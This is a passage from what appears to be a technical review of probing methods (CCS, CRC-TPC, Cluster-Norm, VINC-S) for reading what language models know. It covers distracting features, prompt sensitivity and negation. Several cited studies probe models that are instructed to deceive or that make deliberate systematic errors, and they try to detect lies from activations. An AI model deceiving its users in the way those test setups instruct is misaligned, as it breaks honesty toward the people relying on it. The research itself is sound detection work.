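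This experiment does not establish that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. The text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same answers if it only detected whether the two words matched. Such a probe would detect a combination of the answer word and a word in the prompt, as in the "Banana" example. Under either explanation, the probe does not report the sentiment of the review.

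*Cluster-norm* repeated the test on Mistral-7B and found a weaker effect. CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on the reviews, but few of its probes followed Alice's opinion. CRC-TPC reached 68%. In the other models tested, Alice's opinion often did distract the probes, though less than in the original experiment.

### A character's implied opinion

The task in the third experiment was to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose a topic. Alice was always right in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she gave wrong answers for both texts about companies, with the explanation that she disliked capitalism. No phrase in the prompt stated an opinion about the question itself. The introduction was also the same for every question, so a probe could not separate the questions by detecting a different word in it.

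Half of the test questions were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to resolve the sign ambiguity. Including the company questions could have reversed the sign of a probe that followed Alice, which would have hidden the effect.

For Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers to the company questions. The probes did relatively well on the other topics, so they had not generally failed to learn the task. CRC-TPC and k-means answered the company questions accurately, even though a plot of the activations showed separate groups for company and non-company questions. The distracting feature was therefore present even where it did not affect accuracy.

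Neither T5 model reproduced this result. With both prompts, T5-11B scored about 60% on non-company questions and much higher on company questions, which suggests that its probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on both kinds of question.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate and none consistently gave Alice's answers. CRC-TPC scored 100% on company questions with either prompt. The paper suggests that model size most likely explains the difference, since Chinchilla is ten times larger, but it does not test this.

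The same replication also contains evidence in favour of probing. The modified prompt lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers to company questions from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. These models were completing a text about what Alice would say, so following Alice was a reasonable continuation. The probes on Mistral-7B still mostly gave the right topic. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for this situation. The implied opinion can mislead CCS, but the evidence for this comes from one large model.

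### Why CCS and CRC-TPC often agree

CRC-TPC has no consistency loss. If the consistency loss were what led CCS to truth, the two methods should often find different features. Farquhar and colleagues counted how often they gave the same answer, averaging over ten CCS seeds. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 82% if both are 90% accurate. In every case, the observed agreement was higher than independence would give.

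Agreement above the independent level is weak evidence on its own. Some questions are harder than others, so two probes that both detected truth would also share many errors. But there is a mathematical reason to expect the methods to behave alike. Let X and Y be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair. Their averages over the dataset are zero, so, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* shows,

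Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all pairs. CRC-TPC chooses the direction that makes this variance largest. The terms E(X²) and E(Y²) are large when the projections are far from zero, which also makes the probabilities confident. The term −2E(XY) is positive when the projections tend to have opposite signs, which makes the probabilities consistent. For example, projections of 2 and −1.5 have a squared difference of 12.25, while 2 and 1.5 have a squared difference of only 0.25.

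A direction that suits CRC-TPC therefore tends to suit CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons (2023) that CRC-TPC was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original results of Burns and colleagues. They conclude that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. This is too strong as a general rule, because the two methods do not always find the same direction. Schouten and Bloem later found 91% for CCS and 56% for CRC-TPC on one set of comparisons.

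### Many directions or many features?

A related problem appears without any added distraction. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes Roger's recursive CCS, a series of 20 perpendicular probes. For UnifiedQA, with probes trained on all the datasets together, removing the first CCS direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

Finding the direction that represents the model's beliefs is harder than choosing among 20 candidates because, as Roger notes, combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, which someone could check one by one.

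Burns replied that many directions may sort the questions in the same way, and an example from Roger shows how. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe along any single coordinate then classifies every text correctly. These probes are all perpendicular to each other, but they give identical answers.

Roger also tried removing the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, instead of a CCS direction. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. This fits the example, where removing one coordinate leaves all the others but removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) leaves nothing. Burns takes Roger's result as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature, spread over many directions. This remains uncertain without a comparison of the probes' answers.

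The "Banana" experiment is the clearer case of competing features, because its directions sort the questions differently. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that there are many such features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own knowledge. They expect that adding conditions to the loss would exclude random words but not these simulated beliefs. This is a conjecture, and their implied-opinion experiment comes closest to testing it.

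Roger also found that random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation chooses the better of the two signs, so a random probe cannot score below 50%. If true and false texts differ strongly, most directions will also reflect some of the difference. In the example above, almost any random direction would classify every text correctly.

Roger describes the advantage of CCS over random probes as real but not huge. Burns disagrees because a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubts that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. Both agree that future work should report the random probe as a baseline. A high baseline score suggests that truth is prominent in the dataset, which would make the dataset a poor test of whether CCS can find truth when it is not prominent.

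### Removing distractions by clustering

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes removing distracting features before training the probe. Cluster-Norm first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. In the "Banana" example, both texts contain the random word, so the average retains its effect. The answer word and the truth value have opposite effects in the two texts, so those effects cancel out. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups the averages, ideally putting the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

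Each cluster is then normalised separately. All the "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster have the value 1 on the distracting coordinate, so subtracting their mean leaves 0. The same happens to the "negative" texts and to the "Shed" cluster. The truth feature remains because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

The researchers tested this with 50 probes per experiment, using film reviews and layer 24 of Mistral-7B. They applied Cluster-Norm only to the training data and normalised the test questions in the ordinary way, so that the probe could also work on texts outside the original clusters.

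| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster-Norm clearly helps with random words, and it usually helped in the five other models tested. The gap to the supervised probe is still 13 to 17 points. With Alice's opinion, the improvement was smaller across models, and in Phi-2 Cluster-Norm made the probes worse. Cluster-Norm made almost no difference when the researchers changed only the general instructions in the prompt.

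The method can fail if the clusters happen to separate good reviews from bad ones. Every "positive" text in a cluster of good reviews would then be true, so subtracting the mean would remove truth as well. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the pair averages containing no information about knowledge, and states that this seems to hold in practice.

Cluster-Norm also does not remove any direction that combines truth with the distracting feature. For example, a coordinate could be positive for true texts with "Banana" and false texts with "Shed", and negative for the rest. Its mean is already zero within each cluster, so the normalization leaves it in place. A probe along it would answer every "Banana" question correctly and every "Shed" question wrongly.

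### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including CCS, the top principal component, prompting methods and a probe trained with labels on easy number comparisons. Their first dataset, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave two solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was more correct. The researchers then added one of three features to the data, choosing at random which solution it favoured.

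Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had additional or altered punctuation, and within 2 points when one solution was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not measure prominence separately from its effect on accuracy. Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer is also relevant evidence, so the model's own estimate of the right solution may have changed, in addition to any change in what the probes detected.

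Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component method on the professor test. So although it worked with random words, it does not work with every distraction of this kind.

The other datasets needed no added feature. On the political statements in LIAR, CCS, the top principal component and all the other methods except some ensembles followed political leaning more closely than correctness, although the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, all the methods followed political leaning. In Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, one prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. All the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better, except a prompting method that repeatedly used the model's own earlier answers as examples.

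The problem can also arise in natural datasets, which may contain a feature more prominent than the intended one. A clear question in the prompt may not be enough to change this. The same problem affected the probe trained on number comparisons, so using labels from an easier task doesn't necessarily solve it.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, hoping that at least some would detect the right feature. One version takes up to 256 principal components and gives each a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it mostly agrees with the combination so far. Another gives more weight to components that do well on the easy number comparisons. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political-leaning error on LIAR but not the toxicity error on Civil Comments.

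In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report a further experiment that mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political statements. CCS instead separated the mathematics from the politics. The prompting method that reused the model's own answers ended up classifying all the politically liberal statements as correct.

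## How much does accuracy change with the prompt template?

When researchers train one CCS probe on all the prompt templates together, its accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. When they train a new probe for each template, accuracy can differ by 10 points or more between the best and worst templates. Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. both use the term "prompt sensitivity" but measure it differently.

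### Three ways to measure it

A *pooled* measurement trains one probe on all the templates together and scores it on each template separately. A *refitted* measurement trains and scores a separate probe on each template. A *transfer* measurement trains a probe on one template and scores it on another.

| Measurement | Training texts | Test texts | Why accuracy may differ between templates |
|---|---|---|---|
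| Pooled | All templates | Each template in turn | The activations differ |
| Refitted | One template | The same template | The activations differ, or training found another direction |
| Transfer | One template | Another template | The activations differ, and the direction may not suit them |

The choice of measurement can change the conclusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) compared a refitted measurement with a transfer measurement on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructed the model to report it truthfully to an ally but to deceive a rival. Jayabahu varied the wording of this instruction and, for each wording, trained a supervised probe to detect the secret value from conversations with allies, then scored it on conversations with rivals.

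Across 14 wordings, these refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. This fixed probe could detect the true value even under wordings where the refitted probes scored poorly, so a low refitted score does not mean that the wording stopped the model from representing that value.

The refitted scores vary so much because the training labels are ambiguous. With allies, the true value and the answer the instruction requires are always the same, so a probe can learn either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that detects the required answer ranks almost everything backwards. For one wording, the refitted and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

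The 14 wordings also changed how often the model deceived rivals, so they are not paraphrases. But differences in deception rate don't explain the whole range of scores, since two wordings with rates of about 80% gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

### One probe for all templates

Burns and colleagues made the best-known pooled measurement. They report using 8 to 13 templates per dataset, with an average of nine. However, their appendix lists only five for QNLI, a dataset about whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. Some templates differ only slightly. Others rephrase the question more substantially, such as by asking which newspaper section an article would appear in instead of asking for its topic.

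For each model and dataset, they calculated the template spread, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across templates. They then averaged it over the ten datasets, and the table gives these averages in percentage points. "Zero-shot" refers to the model's own answers when the prompt contains no worked examples. The means across models leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

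| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean spread | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 5.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 70.1% |
| CCS | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 83.7% |

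Calibration corrects a model's bias towards one of the two answers. Suppose 50 of 100 reviews are positive, but a template leads the model to answer "positive" for 80. At least 30 answers must be wrong, however well the model separates positive from negative reviews. Calibration moves the threshold until half of the answers are "positive". Burns and colleagues make a similar correction for CCS by normalising the activations of each template separately, so the calibrated answers are the fairer comparison with CCS.

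The abstract of their paper states that CCS "cuts prompt sensitivity in half". This is accurate on average, since CCS's average spread of 3.2 is 46% of the zero-shot spread and 52% of the calibrated one. But the effect varies by model. Compared with calibrated answers, CCS lowers the spread by about 60% in UnifiedQA and by a third in RoBERTa, but raises it from 2.7 to 3.3 in T0. T0 is unusual because most of the templates come from the paper that introduced it, so its training probably included many of them.

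The halving also depends on the pooled design, in which Burns and colleagues trained CCS on every template they later used to test it. The model's own answers involved no such training. The result shows that a probe trained on all the templates can be steadier than the model's answers, but not how steady a probe trained on only one template would be.

Training on more varied data did not reduce the spread further. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all ten datasets at once, the mean spread rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.7 points. In T5 it doubled from 3.0 to 6.0, although accuracy improved by about a point.

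### Why a small spread can be misleading

A classifier that guesses at random can have a smaller template spread than an accurate one. Most of the test sets contain 400 questions, on which random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Choosing the better of the two signs then turns every result below 50% into one above it, so 47% becomes 53%. If the guesses for each template are independent and the sign is chosen separately for each, accuracy will average about 52% with a spread of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the supervised probes.

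The spread in CCS accuracy across prompt templates was almost the same in GPT-J (2.5) as in UnifiedQA (2.7), but average accuracy was 61.7% in GPT-J and 82.1% in UnifiedQA. The GPT-J average probably includes several datasets near chance, where there is little accuracy to lose. The small spread in UnifiedQA is better evidence of stability, because accuracy there could have fallen much further.

Part of the 3.2 points is probably sampling noise and not an effect of wording. At 71% accuracy on 400 questions, each result has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so two templates tested on different sets of questions would differ somewhat by chance. Burns and colleagues used the same questions for every template, which reduces this noise but does not remove it.

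### A misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues changed the template more drastically by putting a string of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt. The table shows accuracy without and with this prefix.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% |
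| T5 | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% |

UnifiedQA is the only model whose answers became much less accurate with the misleading prefix, so it provides nearly all the evidence that CCS resists misleading prompts. In DeBERTa, the accuracy of CCS fell by about 3 points, while that of the model's answers fell by less than one.

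Even in UnifiedQA, the result depends on where the activations come from. The table uses encoder activations. With activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when the prefix was added, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. Without the prefix, accuracy was nearly the same for the encoder and the decoder.

Burns and colleagues infer that activations further from the output are less affected by whatever misleads the model's answers. Results from two other methods on the same encoder activations support this. CRC-TPC's accuracy fell by only 2 points and the supervised probe's did not fall, so the resistance seems to come mainly from the activations rather than from one particular probe.

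A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so it is also unclear what the prefix does to the model. Burns and colleagues looked at which next words UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" ranked highest. Adding the prefix made them less likely, and many of the top candidates were then numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix.

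They take this as some evidence that the model imitates its context. But the model could be imitating the form of the earlier answers rather than their falsehood. The result also doesn't directly explain the lower accuracy, because the zero-shot method only compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", and a number can be more likely than both without changing which of the two is more likely.

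### A new probe for each wording

Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and refitted the probes for each prompt wording. Their default wording gave a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" wording first told the model to interpret each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. The "professor" wording addressed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

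The professor text comes unchanged from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved models' answers. Someone might therefore naturally use it, unlike a prompt that ends with "Banana".

In Chinchilla, the default wording gave lower accuracy than the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. In plots of the activations, true and false answers did not form separate groups with the default wording, but the groups were somewhat clearer with the others. The pattern was weaker in the T5 models. T5-11B mostly performed at chance, so a template effect would be hard to detect. In T5-FLAN-XXL the differences were less systematic, and only k-means with the professor wording clearly improved.

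Farquhar and colleagues also tested training on several templates and found no major effect. On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla and T5-11B but made no difference for T5-FLAN-XXL. On film reviews, a single template was slightly better for Chinchilla, with less variation between seeds. On DBpedia, it was slightly better for T5-11B. Training on several templates therefore doesn't reliably improve a probe, at least when the templates are similarly worded versions of the same request.

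*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeats the three-wording test with Mistral-7B. The results on TruthfulQA varied too much between probes to support a conclusion, and many of its questions were ambiguous. The researchers therefore used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
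| Model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The best wording gave accuracy 10 points higher than the worst for CCS and 13 points higher for CRC-TPC. The template spread is about 4 points for CCS and 6 for CRC-TPC. The CCS spread is not far above the average of 3.2 in the pooled measurement, though the two figures come from different models, datasets and templates. Normalising each cluster separately, which had helped with random words, changed none of these accuracies by more than a point.

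Accuracy can depend much less on wording when a probe is refitted using labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) detects lies by probing a model's activations at its answer to a follow-up question. It trains one probe for the original question, "Did you lie in the last message", and two more for questions about whether the response was honest or truthful. Median balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes, was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each of the others. No wording was best for every model.

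Jayabahu's experiment is the exception because its labels fitted two features equally well. This suggests that changing the wording makes little difference when the training signal clearly identifies one feature, but can determine which feature the probe learns when several satisfy the signal, as in CCS or in Jayabahu's conversations with allies.

### Are the changes in wording really irrelevant?

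Farquhar and colleagues argue that if a method detected knowledge, its results would not depend on whether the prompt includes an instruction to interpret questions literally. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, so the wording should not change its latent knowledge. They describe the template as a free choice that greatly affects the result.

One reply is that the instruction can change which answer is correct. For example, "It never boils" is a literally false answer to "What happens if you watch a pot of water on the stove?", but it fits the proverb. An instruction to read questions literally specifies which standard to apply, which is relevant if the labels use the same standard.

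A second reply is that a prompt can affect whether the model evaluates a text's truth while processing it, even though the weights stay the same. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS needs a model that is capable of this evaluation and actually performs it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares supervised probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of prompt. One contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the other also asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two resulting directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. Rewording the request had much less effect, and probes trained with different wordings had very similar directions.

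All three wordings in the TruthfulQA test already ask for a judgement, so this finding doesn't fully explain the difference between them. The CommonClaim results suggest that the professor wording also made truth more prominent without making the model better informed. The supervised probe reached 81% with every wording, so the activations contained about the same amount of linearly available information about truth each time. With the professor wording, the label-free probes became more accurate, while the model's own answers became less accurate.

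In the researchers' plots, true and false answers also lined up slightly better with the top principal component under the literal and professor wordings. The researchers suggest that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature, for example when a model simulates an expert. But the literal wording doesn't mention an expert, and it improved CRC-TPC just as much as the professor wording did.

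*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tests probes that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Asking the model to reason before answering did not lower its accuracy on science and common-sense questions, but it could substantially change how well the probes worked. The probes generally did worst when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation. The researchers suggest that such explanations add formulaic wording that carries little information about correctness.

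*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests how context affects three kinds of probe on four models. Supporting or contradicting sentences changed the probes' estimates of whether a statement was true, as they should, but irrelevant sentences also had a sizeable effect. Some sensitivity to wording is therefore an error, even if an instruction to judge carefully can legitimately change the result.

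Farquhar and colleagues are too quick to call the instruction irrelevant, since a better prompt may help a label-free probe find truth, as it did on CommonClaim. Their practical objection still holds, however, because researchers needed labels to tell that the prompt was better.

### Making paraphrase invariance part of the objective

Another approach is to require the probe to give the same answer for every wording. EleutherAI built this requirement into VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), reasoning that a consistent person who believes "Cats are mammals" should be equally confident in any paraphrase of it.

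The method starts with n statements, each in k paraphrases, together with their negations. Let Xᵢ⁺ hold the activations of the paraphrases of statement i, and Xᵢ⁻ those of its negation. Averaging over the paraphrases gives one activation for each statement and one for its negation, and the matrices X̄⁺ and X̄⁻ hold these averages for the whole dataset. VINC-S then finds the direction w of length 1 that maximises

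wᵀ(αV + βI + γN + σS)w

The weights α, β, γ and σ are zero or positive, and the four matrices are

V = Cov(X̄⁺) + Cov(X̄⁻)

I = −(1/n) Σᵢ [Cov(Xᵢ⁺) + Cov(Xᵢ⁻)]

N = −Cov(X̄⁺, X̄⁻) − Cov(X̄⁻, X̄⁺)

S = Cov([x̄_T, x̄_F])

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the coordinates vary and whether they vary together. V rewards directions along which different statements have different scores. I penalises directions along which paraphrases of the same statement have different scores. N rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. The optional term S uses labels to reward a large distance between the average activation for true statements, x̄_T, and the average for false ones, x̄_F.

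For example, suppose that three paraphrases of "Cats are mammals" have scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 along one direction, and 3, 0 and −3 along another. The variance is about 0.007 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the term I penalises the second direction, which mostly reflects the wording, far more. The average score along the second direction is 0, and if it is also 0 for every other statement, V is 0 for that direction.

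The invariance term can only remove features that change between paraphrases. It would not have solved the problem with COPA, where the probe's direction appeared to separate unpleasant events from pleasant ones, because "I burnt my dinner" is still unpleasant when reworded. It also would not remove political leaning, or a random word or character's opinion that appeared in every paraphrase of a question.

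EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark with 12 tasks whose models answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt but make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. EleutherAI trained the probes on easier questions with "Alice" and scored them on harder questions with "Bob", to see whether the probes still detected the truth when the model's answers were false.

The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. Using only the supervision term, which amounts to taking the difference between the average true and false activations, gave 0.63. Weighting V and N equally and setting the other two weights to zero, which is CRC-TPC applied to the paraphrase averages, gave 0.611. All the best settings included V and left out N, the term that most resembles the consistency condition in CCS.

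EleutherAI calls the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful because no method generalised predictably better than the others. All the differences were small, and the researchers write only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Even the lead of 0.018 over the difference in means may be overstated, since the researchers found the best settings by comparing many combinations on the same benchmark.

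The invariance term may also have added little because two other steps already reduced the effect of wording. Before training, EleutherAI removed linear information about which paraphrase each activation came from, and during evaluation it averaged the scores over all the paraphrases. The main results don't show whether the invariance term reduced template spread, because they measure generalisation from "Alice" to "Bob".

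EleutherAI also cites later work in which paraphrase invariance did not help when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. EleutherAI still considers the idea worth revisiting because more capable models may represent paraphrases more consistently.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) applies a similar idea to the language model itself. The model answers each question with several templates, and an answer that more than half of the templates produce becomes the training target for all of them. This needs no labels, but it can teach the model to repeat an error consistently. If three of five templates produce the same wrong answer and the other two produce the right one, the model is trained to give the wrong answer on all five.

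## Does a probe trained on one wording work on another?

A probe trained on one wording often fails on another, even when all its training labels are correct. For example, most of the supervised probes in a 2023 test did worse than guessing on statements containing "not". This is a harder test than the pooled and refitted measurements, because the probe's direction is fixed before it is applied to the new wording.

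Labels solve some of CCS's problems. They remove the sign ambiguity by determining which class means "true". They also remove much of the variation between seeds, because the loss for logistic regression, with the usual penalty on large weights, has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. (Supervised probes with several layers still vary with the seed.) But labels only constrain a probe on the wording used in training. If every training statement is short and affirmative, a feature that matches truth only in short, affirmative statements fits the labels as well as truth does.

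### What a new wording can do to the activations

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. With the training wording, every true statement has the activation (1, 0) and every false one has (−1, 0). The probe therefore classifies a statement as true if the first coordinate is above zero. The table shows three invented ways a new wording could change the activations, with equal numbers of true and false statements.

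| Effect of the new wording | True and false activations | Old probe | Old probe after subtracting the new mean | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shifts | (4, 0) and (2, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Truth changes direction | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Truth disappears | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the new wording shifts all the activations together, the old probe classifies every statement as true, but its AUROC is still 1 because true statements still score higher than false ones. Subtracting the new mean corrects this without any labels. If the direction that separates true statements from false ones changes, the probe has to be refitted. In both cases the model still represents which statements are true, and only the probe fails. If the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones, the model's representation has changed,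 and no probe can recover the difference.

### Training CCS on a few pairs from one template

Burns and colleagues ran an early transfer test for CCS, although they designed it to find out how much data the method needs. For each model and dataset, they trained CCS on k contrast pairs from only the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, then scored the probe on all the templates for that dataset. They tried k = 1, 2, 4 and so on, with 32 random draws for each value. More pairs helped, but CCS often did well with few pairs and sometimes with only one. The results varied greatly between datasets.

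This suggests that a direction found with one template can work on others, but choosing that template requires labels, because zero-shot accuracy compares the model's answers with the correct ones. The average also includes the training template, and a small k can lower accuracy on every template, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing the wording. That would require comparing each probe's accuracy on the template it was trained on with its accuracy on the others.

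Normalisation may have helped too. With a single training pair (k = 1), subtracting means computed from that pair alone would leave only zeros, so the means must have come from more texts. If Burns and colleagues calculated separate means for each template, as in their main experiments, subtracting them would have removed any constant shift in activations between wordings.

They certainly made this kind of correction when they trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on another, calculating separate means for each dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, slightly higher than the 71.2% for training and testing on the same dataset. The answer words often changed as well, for example from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". A CCS direction can therefore still work when more than the template changes, at least when a batch of unlabelled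 texts in the new format is available to calculate the means.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested supervised probes on negated statements. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so a probe for truth should change its output too. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, for LLaMA 30b. The training statements covered animals, cities, capitals, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.

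These probes generally did well on a topic left out of training. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and negated statements about companies, five of the six results were worse than chance. About half of the negated statements were true.

The below-chance scores on negated statements suggest that the probes partly detected whether a statement would be true without the "not". A probe that ignores "not" and classifies about 90% of plain statements correctly will classify only about 10% of their negations correctly. One explanation that Levinstein and Herrmann suggest is that the probes learned a feature such as "true and contains no negation", but a probe for that feature would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%.

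Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set, together with the plain versions of the facts they were testing. Accuracy on negated facts was still poor, including when they swapped the roles of the two topics. They conclude that the original probes probably did not find truth. The second experiment adds less support than it seems to, because the 550 negations were only about 3% of the roughly 16,600 training statements, so a probe could ignore "not" and still fit almost all the labels. They accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes.

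They doubt that more examples would solve the general problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, widely believed or written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that detects "true and in the style of Wikipedia" would look perfect until it was tested on statements in another style. More varied training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but the statements needed to rule out the rest may be too debatable to label.

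CCS also did badly when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a statement and its negation. The loss was consistently low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The test pairs had the same form as the training pairs, so this was not a transfer failure.

Some supervised probes do work on negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* discusses published probes that transferred well from statements about cities to negated translations. These probes used different models and data from those that failed, so the comparison does not show why only one set transferred.

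### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the model itself causes probes to fail when the wording changes. They altered the statements in a dataset, then trained and tested a new probe on the altered text. If a probe trained on misspelt statements cannot separate true misspelt statements from false ones, a mismatch between training and test wording cannot be the cause.

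The study tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were True-False (simple statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell), TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (science questions), and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects). The study measured how well each model separated true from false using a linear probe, a non-linear probe like Azaria and Mitchell's, and P(True), a method that uses the model's output instead of its activations. In P(True), the model is given six worked examples and then labels a statement correct or incorrect. The score is the probability of "correct" divided by the total probability of the two options.

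To measure how unusual the altered text was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)]

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text unlike the training data should have a higher perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, whose training data is public. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to contain sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and sequence frequency.

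The table shows how each alteration affected the non-linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False dataset.

| Alteration | Perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One to five random character edits | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| A stray punctuation mark every 25 to 5 characters | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| "Yoda" word order ("Much to learn, you still have") | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
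| Machine translation into French or Spanish | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | No change | No change |

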